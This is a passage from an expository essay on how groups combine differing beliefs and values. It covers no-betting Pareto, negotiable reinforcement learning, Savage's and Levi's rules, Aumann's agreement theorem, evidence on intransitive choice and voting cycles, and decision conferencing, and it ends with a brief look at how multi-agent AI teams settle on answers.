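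Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, compare this deal with a bet on the price of oil. Ann and Bill have $1 each. Ann gives a price above $100 a barrel a probability of 2/3, and Bill gives it 1/3. If they bet their dollars, each expects to end up with $1.33. But the bet favors Ann only if the probability is above one half and favors Bill only if it is below, so no single belief would make both want the bet.

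Under their no-betting condition, one option dominates another if everyone it affects prefers it by their own beliefs and some single belief would make them all prefer it. The start-up meets this condition, but the oil bet and the duel don't. Each man needs more than a 5/6 chance of winning to prefer the duel, and no single belief can give both men that chance.

Alice and Bob's shared preference for y also fails the no-betting test. Alice would prefer y only if the probability of s₁ were below 0.25, and Bob only if it were above 0.5. Dick and Jane's shared preference, which ruled out every compromise between their positions, fails for the same reason. Given their utilities, Dick prefers the first of their two gambles when the probability of E is below about 0.13, and Jane prefers it when the probability is above about 0.27. Under the test, their shared preference no longer rules out an average.

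An outsider can apply the test without knowing what anyone believes. By a theorem in the same paper, a belief that justifies a swap for everyone exists exactly when, for every choice of weights on the people involved, the weighted sum of their utilities rises in at least one state. In the oil bet, Ann and Bill have $2 between them in every state, with or without the bet, so the sum with equal weights never rises and the bet fails. A regulator could therefore check a trade between two pension funds using only their stated utilities.

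The single belief need not belong to anyone in the group, or even lie between the members' beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues defend this by arguing that if each member may be wrong, they may all be wrong. Someone who finds this too permissive could require every member to prefer the option under each member's beliefs. The start-up also meets this requirement. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that the single-belief test may be too narrow for people who don't have exact probabilities.

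The test is also limited in a more basic way as a decision rule, because it applies only to a swap that everyone already wants and does not rank the remaining options. The partners can use it to rule out a spurious agreement, but it does not help them choose when Ana wants to launch and Ben wants to wait.

### Letting each member keep their own beliefs

Like Dick and Jane, any group can get a complete ranking by adding up its members' expected utilities, each based on that member's own probabilities:

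U(f) = w₁·E₁[u₁(f)] + w₂·E₂[u₂(f)] + … + wₙ·Eₙ[uₙ(f)]

E₁ is the expectation under the first member's beliefs. For Alice and Bob, with equal weights, x scores 4.4 + 4.1 = 8.5 and y scores 5.0 + 6.9 = 11.9, so the group chooses y, which both prefer. With positive weights, the group follows spurious agreements as well as sound ones, so the gentlemen fight.

Ralph Keeney recommends that groups judge options by a weighted sum of their members' expected utilities, as a counterpart to decision analysis for individuals. In his *Foundations for group decision analysis* (2013), each member separately analyses what the group should do. The members don't have to consider the same events or care about the same consequences, so an engineer can analyse the risk of a breakdown while a lawyer analyses the risk of a lawsuit. If each member accepts the assumptions of decision analysis, and the group accepts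 similar ones for its own decision, the group's expected utility must be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities.

Another justification for the sum does not depend on the assumption that the group maximises expected utility. It treats the members' expected utilities as separate criteria, like weight and cost in a design, and assumes that the group's attitude to changes in some of them does not depend on the level of the others. A group that cares about equality might reject this assumption, because a gain for Ana may matter less to it when Ben is badly off.

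The group still has no single set of beliefs. Suppose the firm may pay a bonus to one partner, and each partner cares only about their own bonus. Ana still puts the probability of strong demand at 0.8, and Ben puts it at 0.2. If the bonus is for Ana, the sum is higher when the bonus depends on strong demand than when it depends on a coin toss. If the bonus is for Ben, the coin toss gives the higher sum. The group acts as if strong demand were likely when Ana's money is at stake and unlikely when Ben's is, so no single probability of strong demand fits both choices.

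Keeney's rule also leaves the hardest step, setting the weights, to the group. To do this, the members have to compare their utilities and consider each person's importance or power. French and Argyris doubted that anyone in the group could supply a common scale for comparing utilities, but any rule that adds up utilities needs one, including the rules that average beliefs.

### Agreeing on a plan in advance

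If the group keeps the same weights and recalculates the sum after each piece of evidence, it can miss gains that all its members expect. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) imagines a robot that will divide a cake between its two owners, here called Ana and Ben. Each has a utility of 30 for the whole cake, 20 for half and 0 for none. The robot's camera will show the cake with a red or a green tint. Ana is 90% sure of red, and Ben is 90% sure of green.

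If the robot weights Ana and Ben equally when it decides, it always cuts the cake in half, since 20 + 20 is more than 30. But they could instead tell it to give Ana everything if it sees red and Ben everything if it sees green. Each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this plan, compared with 20 from sharing.

Critch proves that every Pareto efficient plan shifts weight towards the owner whose predictions come true. The reason is short. At the start, an efficient plan maximises w₁·E₁[u₁] + w₂·E₂[u₂] for some pair of weights. Suppose the machine then observes o. The part of that sum which its next action can still affect is:

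w₁·P₁(o)·E₁[u₁ given o] + w₂·P₂(o)·E₂[u₂ given o]

So each owner's weight is multiplied by the probability that he or she gave to what happened. If Ana and Ben start with equal weights, and Ana gave the observation a probability of 0.8 while Ben gave it 0.2, their weights become 4 to 1. A second such observation would make them 16 to 1. In the cake example, red makes the weights 9 to 1, so the robot gives Ana the whole cake. If the owners had been only 60% sure of their predictions, the weights would have been 1.5 to 1, and the robot would still have cut the cake in half, as it does whenever the weights are within 2 to 1.

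If the owners have the same beliefs, the plan maximises a sum of their utilities with fixed weights, as in Harsanyi's theorem. If their beliefs differ, the machine acts like one person who is sure that either Ana or Ben is right about both how the world works and which utilities to pursue, but unsure which of them it is. The machine updates this belief by Bayes' rule, so it carries out its plan consistently. But the belief it acts on doesn't separate the facts from the question of whose wishes count.

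The cake plan also fails the no-betting test, because no single probability of red would make both Ana and Ben prefer it to sharing. Ana prefers it only if that probability is above 2/3, and Ben only if it is below 1/3. Whatever probability they use, the plan gives them an expected total of 30, while sharing gives them 40. Whether they should adopt the plan depends on whether a group should judge what satisfies its members by each member's own beliefs or by a belief they could all hold.

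Desai, Critch and Russell, in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small simulation of such a machine. It crosses a frozen lake, laid out as a grid, for two owners who want it to reach different goals. The first owner believes that every move succeeds, and the second believes that one move in five goes astray. In a run where every move succeeded, the machine set off towards the second owner's goal but turned towards the first's after eight moves. Eight successes in a row had a probability of 1 under the first owner's beliefs and 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, under the second's, so the first owner's weight had grown about sixfold relative to the second's. In another run, the lake was slippery and the first move went astray. The first owner had considered that impossible, so his weight fell to zero and could never recover.

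Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing owner would expect at each point. The second owner's expectations stayed high until the machine turned, then fell sharply. The first owner's expectations collapsed at once on the slippery lake. Desai and colleagues note that an owner in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating. The simulation measures this temptation but does not test whether real owners would give in to it.

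After the camera shows green, Ana will probably demand half the cake if she still can. She has a reason to keep her word, because she agreed to a bet and lost it, and she would have insisted on the whole cake if the camera had shown red. But nothing she has learned makes Ben's pleasure in cake more important than it was. Her mistake is a reason to trust her less about cameras, but not to give her wishes less weight. Ben can foresee her demand, and he has no reason to promise her the cake on red if she won't give it up on green. Without a contract, or a machine that neither of them can reprogram alone, they are likely to end up sharing the cake and expecting 20 each.

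Guaranteeing each owner a minimum would make the plan easier to keep, but usually at least one owner would then expect less from it at the start. Critch lists other problems a workable agreement would have to solve. An efficient plan can ignore one owner entirely, so the owners must still bargain over the starting weights. They may exaggerate how well they could do without a deal, or misreport their beliefs. Critch also assumes that each owner knows what the other believes and still disagrees. If Ben has seen pictures from the camera and Ana hasn't, she should ask about them before she bets.

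### Leaving some options unranked

The partners could keep a range of probabilities instead of merging their beliefs into one. Unlike an average, the range comes out the same whether they update on evidence before or after forming it. If Ana and Ben regard every probability of strong demand from 0.2 to 0.8 as possible, the range after the survey is 0.43 to 0.92 in either order. But launching is often better than waiting at one end of the range and worse at the other. The group then can't rank the two options and needs another way to choose.

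Savage suggested a rule for groups whose members differ only in their probabilities. For each option, every member works out how far it falls short of the option they consider best. The group picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest:

choose f to minimise the largest value, over all members i, of [best Eᵢ(u) − Eᵢ(u(f))]

Suppose Ana gives strong demand a probability of 0.8, Ben gives it 0.3, and both value waiting at 0.5. For Ben, launching has a shortfall of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. For Ana, waiting has a shortfall of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. They launch because 0.2 is the smaller shortfall. The rule never chooses an option if every member prefers the same alternative, because the option they like less has a larger shortfall for each of them.

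Savage himself remarked that the rule is undemocratic. If ten more partners joined and all agreed with Ben, the firm would still launch, because only the range of opinions matters, not how many people hold each one. The choice can also change when the firm gains an option that it doesn't choose. Suppose the partners could switch to a cheaper product, worth 0.9 to both of them if demand for the original is weak and 0 if it is strong. Ben now prefers switching, which he values at 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so he thinks a launch would lose 0.33. The largest shortfall is now 0.33 for launching, still 0.3 for waiting, and 0.62 for switching (Ana's), so the firm waits.

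The philosopher Isaac Levi left values open as well as beliefs. He argued that a divided group should treat all its members' probabilities, and all weighted averages of them, as permissible, and do the same for their utilities. Under what he called the cross product rule, the group pairs every permissible probability with every permissible utility. It may then choose any option that has the highest expected utility under at least one pair.

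This allows compromise. Ana and Ben's third project, worth 0.6 to each of them, was neither partner's favourite, but it is best under an equal mixture of their utilities. A group that considered only its members' actual positions would have to exclude it.

Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish objected that pairing one person's probability with another's utility creates positions nobody holds. Dick and Jane both prefer the first of their two gambles, but someone with Dick's probability of 0.1 and Jane's utility of 0.4 would value the first at 0.068 and the second at 0.093. Levi's rule therefore lets the pair choose a gamble that both of them like less, although he had appealed to unanimity in defending it. *Value Commitments, Value Conflict, and the Separability of Belief and Value*, Levi's reply, treats the dispute as one about how far belief and value are separable. Combining Dick's probability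 with Jane's utility makes sense if Dick can suspend judgement about E without changing his values, but not if his preferences have to be taken as a whole.

Even when options can be left unranked, the full Pareto condition can leave a member with no weight. Suppose each member has a range of probabilities and prefers one option to another only if it is better at every probability in that range, and the group does the same. Under the full Pareto condition, the group's range must then lie inside the range of every member whose utility gets any weight. This is an earlier theorem, which Nakamura (2025) extends in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* If Ana's range is 0.5 to 0.7 and Ben's is 0.6 to 0.9, the group can use 0.6 to 0.7. If their ranges don't overlap, one of them gets no weight.

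The condition becomes stricter when Nakamura lets members find some probabilities more plausible than others. The group can then give everyone weight only if some probability is among the most plausible for all of them. If Ana finds 0.60 most plausible and Ben 0.61, the group has to ignore one of them, even if their ranges are otherwise almost the same. Nakamura assumes that each member cares about some difference in outcomes that leaves the others indifferent, as is often true of money.

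By contrast, *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) starts from conditions that avoid spurious unanimity, and these lead the group to consider a wider range of beliefs. If Ana finds one belief plausible and Ben finds another plausible, the group must treat some mixture of the two as plausible. The group then takes account of everyone but leaves more options unranked. If it can't rank launching and waiting, it will probably keep doing what it was doing before, which here means Ben gets his way.

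### Talking until beliefs meet

Every rule so far takes the members' beliefs as given, but Aumann's agreement theorem (1976) gives a reason to expect that discussion could remove the disagreement. Aumann proved that people who start from the same probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule can't disagree once their current probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

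To see why, suppose it is common knowledge that Ana now gives strong demand a probability of 0.8 and Ben gives it 0.2. Let K stand for everything that is common knowledge between them. Ben may not know exactly what Ana has learned, but because her 0.8 is common knowledge, anything she could have learned that is consistent with K would have led her to 0.8. The different things she could have learned divide K into separate cases. The probability of strong demand is 0.8 in each case, so it is 0.8 given K. The same reasoning about Ben's information makes it 0.2 given K. But Ana and Ben started from the same probabilities, so the probability of strong demand given K can't be both 0.8 and 0.2.

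In 1982 the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that two people who take turns announcing their current probabilities, and update on what they hear, will eventually agree if there are only finitely many things each might have learned.

Honest discussion can lead a group to a very different probability from the average of its members' opinions. Suppose Ana and Ben both start at 0.5, and each does some research that raises their probability to 0.8. Any pooling rule with weights that add up to 1 leaves the group at 0.8. But if the two pieces of research are independent, each multiplies the odds by 4, and together they give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. Pooling treats the two opinions as if they were based on the same evidence, so partners who haven't yet shared their evidence should do so before pooling.

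However, people can agree without having used all their evidence. Suppose Ana has seen one of two fair coins and Ben has seen the other, and the question is whether the coins match. Each gives a probability of one half, whatever they saw. They agree immediately, and repeating their probabilities would reveal nothing more, although together they have enough evidence to know the answer. To find it, they need to share what they saw as well as their probabilities.

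Agreement theorems like Aumann's depend mostly on the assumption that people start from the same probabilities. Savage's axioms don't require this, and two coherent people with different starting probabilities can share all their evidence and still disagree. Critch's owners must have started from different probabilities, since they know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Gilboa and colleagues take the large volume of trading in financial markets as a sign that real differences in belief persist despite such theorems.

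The theorem also assumes that people report what they think. If Ana wants to launch for reasons of her own, she may overstate demand, and once Ben suspects this, he will learn little from her numbers. When discussion succeeds, the group still has to weigh its members' utilities, but it can do so with one set of beliefs. The table compares what the group keeps and drops under each approach.

| Rule | Keeps | Drops |
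|---|---|---|
| Average utilities and probabilities | A complete ranking based on one set of beliefs | Some shared preferences; consistent updating |
| Average utilities, pool probabilities geometrically | A complete ranking based on one set of beliefs; consistent updating | Some shared preferences; the same answer however finely the group divides the possibilities |
| No-betting test | Shared preferences that a single belief could justify | A complete ranking |
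| Add up members' own expected utilities | A complete ranking; every shared preference | One set of beliefs |
| Plan agreed in advance | Every preference shared at the start; consistency over time | Fixed weights; beliefs separate from values |
| Savage's rule for groups | Every shared preference; a way to choose without merging beliefs | Independence from options nobody picks; any role for numbers |
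| Levi's cross product rule | Room for compromise on both beliefs and values | A complete ranking; some shared preferences |
| Discussion | One set of beliefs, if the members come to agree | Any guarantee of an answer in time |

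## How coherent and how accurate real people and groups are

The argument for a single decision maker compares groups with an ideal individual. Real people fall short of that ideal, and real groups may not fail as often as the theorems allow. Even a perfectly consistent decision maker can be wrong about the facts, like a man who trusts his horoscope. Psychologists use "coherence" to mean consistency and "correspondence" to mean agreement with the facts or good results. McComb and colleagues report that Konstantinos Katsikopoulos applied this distinction in 2009 to the dispute over Arrow's theorem in engineering. In his view, Franssen's arguments are about coherence, while Scott and Antonsson's are about correspondence.

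### Cycles in one person's choices

The mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, give the three descriptions:

| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| B | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
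| C | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

*Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (May, 1954) reports how 62 students chose between pairs of three candidates, A, B and C. A was better than B on two of three criteria, B was better than C on two, and C was better than A on two. Seventeen students chose in a cycle, taking A over B, B over C and C over A. The other 45 had no cycle, and 21 of them ranked the candidates by intelligence. May concluded that in many economic situations utility theory does not describe people's preferences even approximately.

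Chance alone could explain the number of cycles. A student who tossed a coin for each of the three choices would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, so 62 such students would produce 15 or 16 on average. But about half of those cycles would run the other way, with B over A, C over B and A over C, and none of May's did. May inferred that the 17 students had taken a kind of majority vote among the criteria.

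Another explanation is that their preferences changed between questions. Suppose a student judges each pair by whichever criterion comes to mind, and all three are equally likely. She then prefers A to B with probability 2/3, and likewise B to C and C to A. The chance of May's cycle is 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 8/27, and the chance of the reverse cycle is 1/27. Among 62 students, we would expect about 18 to give May's cycle and 2 to give the reverse, close to the 17 and 0 that May found. This can't be the whole explanation, because it also predicts that only about 9 students would rank the candidates by intelligence. But it shows how someone who has a transitive ranking at every moment can still give cyclic answers.

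Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* that researchers have often mistaken changing preferences for cyclic ones. They imagine a professor who always picks the nearer of two meeting places and teaches in a different building on each of three days. Over many meetings, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. Her choices form the same cycle as the majority votes in Condorcet's example, with days in place of voters.

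There is a way to test for real cycles even if someone's ranking keeps changing. Write P(x, y) for the probability that she chooses x over y. She must prefer x to y and y to z at the same time with a probability of at least P(x, y) + P(y, z) − 1. Whenever she does, a transitive ranking also puts x above z. So if all her rankings are transitive:

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1

The professor scores 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the highest passing score. Someone who chose x over y 90% of the time, y over z 90% of the time and x over z only 70% of the time would score 1.1 and fail, even though her most frequent choices consistently rank x first, y second and z third.

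The best-known evidence for cyclic preferences is an experiment the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969. He selected eight of 18 volunteers who seemed prone to cycles and had them choose 20 times between each pair of five gambles. When Regenwetter and colleagues applied their test to his data, only one of the eight failed it by more than chance could easily explain. They then repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not screened for cycles, using three sets of gambles. Only two of the 54 results failed, both from the same student. They also tested 107 sets of pooled answers from other studies, including May's, and four failed, about as many as expected by chance.

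In *Transitive mate preferences*, Wang, He and He (2021) had people choose repeatedly between potential romantic partners. They found that each person's choices rarely formed cycles, and that transitive models best described most people's choices.

Other researchers have looked for gambles that produce cycles more reliably. Suppose that lottery A pays $2, $4 or $9, B pays $1, $6 or $8, and C pays $3, $5 or $7, with each prize equally likely. A prize drawn from A is larger than one drawn from B in five cases out of nine, and the same is true of B against C and of C against A. A person who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, although all three pay $5 on average. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries on this principle and concluded that people's choices among them form cycles,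 even after allowing for noise.

Cycles can also come from rules that seem sensible. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe an employer who prefers the more intelligent of two applicants, but ignores IQ differences of less than three points and goes by experience instead. Suppose applicant A has an IQ of 116 and seven years of experience, B has an IQ of 118 and three years, and C has an IQ of 120 and none. The employer prefers A to B and B to C because of experience, but C to A because of IQ. Tversky found people who used a rule like this without prompting. Bar-Hillel and Margalit add that people who notice a cycle in their own choices usually want to escape it and can do so by making trade-offs, as the engineer could between weight and cost.

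However, a lack of cycles doesn't show that someone has a fixed ranking. Rubinstein and Segal study a person who has no ranking and compares two lotteries by imagining one outcome from each. Her choices among three lotteries form a cycle less than a third of the time. In one variant, with two prizes per lottery and someone else choosing the order of the comparisons, the figure is at most 1 in 16. Anyone whose ranking is transitive at each moment likewise passes Regenwetter and colleagues' test, even if the ranking changes from one minute to the next. A decision analyst needs preferences that stay the same long enough to use. A manager who decides alone probably won't pay a broker for a series of trades that leaves her where she started, but she may well answer the same question differently from one day to the next.

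### How often majorities form cycles

Kelly (1974), in *Voting Anomalies, the Number of Voters, and the Number of Alternatives*, assumed that every voter is equally likely to hold any ranking and studied how the chance of intransitive majority preferences depends on the size of the group and the number of options. On the same assumption, the chance that no option beats all the others in two-way votes is:

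| Voters | Three options | Four options | Five options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 11% | 16% |
| 5 | 7% | 14% | 20% |
| Very many | 9% | 18% | 25% |

With three options and an odd number of voters, the figures in the table are the chance of a cycle. With more options, the chance of a cycle is higher than the figures in the table, because the losing options can form a cycle among themselves. Adding options changes the chance much more than adding voters does.

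People's rankings are rarely random, which makes majority choices more coherent, especially in large electorates. If many voters lean even slightly towards the same ranking, there will usually be a clear majority on each pair of options, and those majorities will form a consistent ranking. A committee of three or five benefits less, because one unusual member can reverse a majority.

Records of real votes fit this pattern. In 2014 Adrian Van Deemen reviewed published studies covering 265 elections and found a majority cycle in 25 of them, about 9%. That figure may be too high for elections in general if researchers were more likely to write about elections with cycles. Andrew Myers, a computer scientist who runs an online voting service, found cycles in 17% of its polls with at least 10 votes, but in only about 2% of those with at least 100. In a collection of 189 American elections from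 2004 to 2022 in which voters ranked the candidates, only one had a cycle, a 2021 race for a Minneapolis City Council seat.

These figures support Riker's critics, who argued that cycles are rare in mass elections. They are less reassuring for small groups that have to choose from a long list, such as partnerships or design teams. Such groups could also most easily let one person decide.

### Five voting rules and a set of mugs

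Cycles are only one way for a voting rule to fail. McComb and colleagues measured how often five rules broke Arrow's conditions when people's preferences were realistic. They asked 51 students to handle 22 ceramic mugs with different heights, base widths and handles and rate each from 1 to 10. The students also rated two identical mugs, and the researchers discarded the answers of the 15 students whose ratings for these differed by more than a point. So almost three in ten students failed a simple consistency check within a 25-minute session, before the researchers combined anyone's preferences.

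From the other 36 students' ratings, the researchers estimated a utility function for each person that covered all 27 possible designs. They then generated new utility functions with the same statistical pattern to create simulated teams of 3 to 15 people, each choosing among 3 to 6 mugs. They ran 1,000 teams for each combination of team size and number of mugs, and repeated the exercise with random rankings. The five rules were:

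- Plurality ranks the mugs by how many first choices they get.
- Veto ranks them by how few last choices they get.
- The Borda count gives points for every position.
- Instant runoff repeatedly removes the mug with the fewest first choices.
- Copeland's rule holds a majority vote on every pair and ranks the mugs by their wins minus their losses.

To test independence, the researchers removed mugs from the list or added others, and checked whether the order of the remaining mugs changed. They also checked the Pareto condition and whether any single member could get a better group ranking by misreporting their own. The table shows how often each rule failed:

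| Rule | Broke independence or Pareto: mug preferences | Broke independence or Pareto: random rankings | A member could gain by lying: mug preferences | A member could gain by lying: random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 96.1% | 98.8% | 5.4% | 19.1% |
| Veto | 95.7% | 98.8% | 43.5% | 26.0% |
| Borda | 60.9% | 88.2% | 22.7% | 28.4% |
| Instant runoff | 95.5% | 98.1% | 2.9% | 13.0% |
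| Copeland | 33.4% | 84.9% | 2.5% | 11.9% |

Copeland's rule did best on every measure. It can break independence only if majority voting produces a cycle or a tie, and both are less common when people's tastes are similar. When the team was large compared with the number of mugs, the rule met the conditions more than 80% of the time and gave nobody a reason to lie about their preferences more than 98% of the time. McComb and colleagues therefore suggest splitting a design team into small groups that each develop one concept, then having the whole team vote on the resulting concepts.

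The failure rates look high partly because the test is strict. A rule failed if a change to the list reversed the order of any two mugs, even the two that everyone liked least. A team that only wants to pick a winner can ignore many of these failures. Borda and Copeland never violated the Pareto condition, while plurality violated it in about one in eight mug teams.

The simulations also left out discussion, and they drew every team's tastes from a single cluster, which built in some agreement. McComb and colleagues acknowledge that people might divide more sharply over a complex product with difficult trade-offs, which would bring the results closer to those for random rankings. The study measured only coherence, not whether any of the rules picked mugs that would sell.

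### When a majority is more accurate than its members

Condorcet's jury theorem is about accuracy. Suppose three jurors each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

With eleven jurors the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101 it is right about 98% of the time. The theorem also works in reverse. If each juror has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time, and adding more jurors lowers that percentage further.

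Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy, since colleagues tend to read the same reports and talk to the same people. Suppose their shared evidence is sound two thirds of the time, and each of them then has an 80% chance of being right. The rest of the time the evidence is misleading, and each has only a 20% chance. Each person is still right 60% of the time overall, but a majority gains much less:

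| Members | Independent errors | Shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 63% |
| 11 | 75% | 66% |
| 101 | 98% | 67% |

However many people join, the majority can't be much more accurate than the evidence they share. To improve on two thirds, the group needs someone who has seen different evidence.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than the group's best member. If Ana is right 80% of the time and Ben and Chloe are each right 60% of the time, all independently, a majority of the three is right about 74% of the time. The firm would do better to let Ana decide. Even if she had ten colleagues like Ben and Chloe, a majority of the eleven would be right only about 79% of the time.

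But if the firm knows how good everyone's judgment is, it can do better by giving Ana extra votes. The best weights are proportional to the logarithm of each person's odds of being right, so Ana's vote should count about 3.4 times as much as anyone else's. The eleven would then be right about 83% of the time. If the group were only Ana, Ben and Chloe, the same weights would let Ana outvote the other two, which amounts to putting her in charge. This is a much better reason for having one decision maker than Arrow's theorem, but it depends on knowing that Ana's judgment is better than her colleagues', and it applies only to questions of fact.

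### Experiments with groups and individuals

The economists Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, and John Morgan compared individuals with committees in a 2005 study. Princeton students played central bankers in a simulated economy, setting an interest rate to keep inflation and unemployment close to their targets. At some point government spending changed, and the students had to detect this from noisy data and react. They lost points for missing the targets and for every change in the interest rate. They played alone and in groups of five. Some groups decided by majority vote, while others had to be unanimous.

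The groups' scores were about 3% or 4% higher than the individuals'. The groups also didn't wait for more data than the individuals did before they acted, even when they had to be unanimous. The results were much the same in a second task, in which students had to work out when the mix of red and blue balls in an urn had changed.

Blinder and Morgan later ran the monetary experiment at Berkeley with groups of four and eight, some of which had a designated leader. Groups again did better than individuals. Groups with leaders did no better than those without, and the larger groups did only slightly better than the smaller ones. The students shared a score, so they had no conflicting preferences to settle, and they could all see the same data. At least under those conditions, the results are evidence against the claim that groups decide worse or more slowly than individuals. The experiment also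 compared groups with typical students, whereas an organisation looking for a single decision maker would hope to find someone better than typical.

Groups can also be more coherent than individuals. In 2012 the economists Gary Charness and Matthias Sutter reviewed experiments comparing the two and concluded that groups are less prone to errors of reasoning. One of the experiments, which Charness ran with Edi Karni and Dan Levin, used a well-known question about Linda, an outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student. The question is whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Without a reward for the right answer, 58% of individuals got this wrong, compared with 48% of pairs and 26% of groups of three.

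Majority voting can't explain the improvement, because if 58% of people are wrong, a majority of three will be wrong about 62% of the time. But if one person who sees the answer can always convince the other two, a group of three fails only when all its members are wrong, which happens 0.58³ or about 20% of the time. The actual figure of 26% is close to that. Discussion helped because the right answer to this question is easy to explain. It would probably help less with a forecast of demand, where the member who is right can't prove it.

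Charness and Sutter also found that groups are more selfish than individuals. In games where both sides gain if they trust each other, groups often trust less than individuals do. A group may therefore be better at pursuing its own interests and still leave both sides with less money.

Discussion can fail badly if the members know different things. Suppose building A has six advantages and building B has four. Ana, Ben and Chloe each know all four of B's advantages but only two of A's, with no overlap between them in which of A's they know. Each therefore counts four advantages for B and two for A, so all three would vote for B. If they pooled what they know, they would see that A is better by six to four.

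In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus had four-person groups of students choose among candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When each member knew only some of that candidate's merits, only 18% did, although the group together had the same information. The members mostly discussed what they all already knew. In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind and found that groups with scattered information were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members had all of it.

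These groups failed on correspondence, and no voting rule would have helped. Their members agreed, so there was no cycle and no violation of the Pareto condition. Letting Ana choose the building wouldn't help either if she relied only on what she knew. She would need to find out what Ben and Chloe know, and they may not realise that it matters.

### One accountable person and a group of advisers

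Many decision analysts have a group build the model and one accountable person make the decision, instead of relying on a committee or a person working alone. Lawrence Phillips, who has worked this way for more than 50 years, describes it in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*. The decision conference began more or less by accident in the 1970s, when the head of Westinghouse's elevator division brought about 20 managers to a workshop planned for a few people. The analyst Cameron Peterson worked with all of them for three days, and they left with a report they had agreed on.

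The participants supply the options, probabilities and values. The facilitator tests whether any disputed numbers would change the result, but never recommends an option. Phillips calls a model "requisite" when it is good enough to resolve the problem. For him, one sign of this is that the participants no longer get new ideas from it.

One of Phillips's clients ran a British manufacturer whose best-selling product had nearly killed a user. The board had refused to change the design 11 times in 11 months. Phillips and the managers built a decision tree that gave the new design an expected value of £81.6 million and the old one £77.2 million. Three board members disputed some of the probabilities. When Phillips tried their figures, the old design had the higher expected value only if he made all three sets of changes at once. Nobody believed all three, so the board approved the new design.

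The new design was better under each board member's own figures, so the members didn't have to merge their beliefs. Their agreement wasn't spurious either, because they all judged the designs by what the company would earn, and the original figures were a single set of beliefs that justified the choice for everyone. The model also valued a smooth launch at £88.8 million but gave it a probability of only 0.6. The managing director realised from this that it would be worth spending up to £11.6 million, the difference between £88.8 million and the value of the old design, to make sure the launch went well. He thought he could make a smooth launch almost certain for less than half that amount.

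The method can also separate beliefs from values. Starting in 2005, a British government committee used it to compare nine ways of storing or disposing of radioactive waste on 26 criteria. Outside experts scored the options, while local governments, members of the public and other groups judged how much each criterion should count. Burying the waste deep underground came out best under every group's weights, and all nine committee members agreed for the first time. One of them, a former chair of Greenpeace in Britain, had said he would never accept deep disposal. When Phillips asked why he had changed his mind, he answered, "Because all the other options are worse!" The government accepted the recommendation in 2006 but had still not chosen a site 19 years later.

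These cases show that groups can agree on what to do without agreeing on every number. They are much weaker evidence that the resulting decisions are better. For example, Phillips reports that a drug company used a model to find a set of projects worth $1.37 billion more than its existing plan. That figure comes from the model's own estimates, so it can't show that the model was right.

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a decision was good. In 2009 staff at the European Medicines Agency used a decision tree to compare approving swine flu vaccines in September with waiting a month for more data. The tree predicted that early approval would prevent about 75,000 deaths and serious illnesses. The vaccines were ready for use that autumn, but the pandemic was mild compared with the one in 1918. The decision may still have been right given what the staff knew.

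Phillips's evidence consists of cases he and his colleagues worked on. One of his main signs of success is that the decision maker no longer feels uneasy, but people can lose their unease and still be wrong. He also expects discussion to change participants' attitudes to risk, which may help them agree without making them more accurate. A stronger test would compare the results of managers working alone, committees that vote, and managers who build a model with their staff, all on the same problems.

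The experiments suggest two ways a decision conference might improve accuracy. The facilitator could ask every participant for evidence on each part of the problem, which might bring out facts that an ordinary discussion would miss. The facilitator could also collect each person's estimates privately before the meeting, so that one confident speaker doesn't lead everyone into the same error.

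## Systems made of several AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, often with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Developers now run many agents in teams, and the agents' goals determine which theorems about groups apply to them. Agents that share a goal but have different information need to coordinate, which Arrow's theorem doesn't address. Agents that act for people with conflicting goals have the same problem as Ana, Ben and Chloe. An aggregation problem can also arise within a single model if its developer trained it on the judgements of many people who disagree.

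### How teams settle on an answer

*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) reports that when several agents work on a question with one right answer, most teams use a majority vote, a judge or consensus. In a vote, the most common answer usually wins. In a variant from *Voting or Consensus* (2025), each agent sees a numbered list of the team's answers and replies with the number of the one it thinks is best. A judge is an agent that picks the team's answer, so the team has a single decision maker. Under consensus, the agents talk until none objects, and designers usually limit the number of rounds so the discussion ends.

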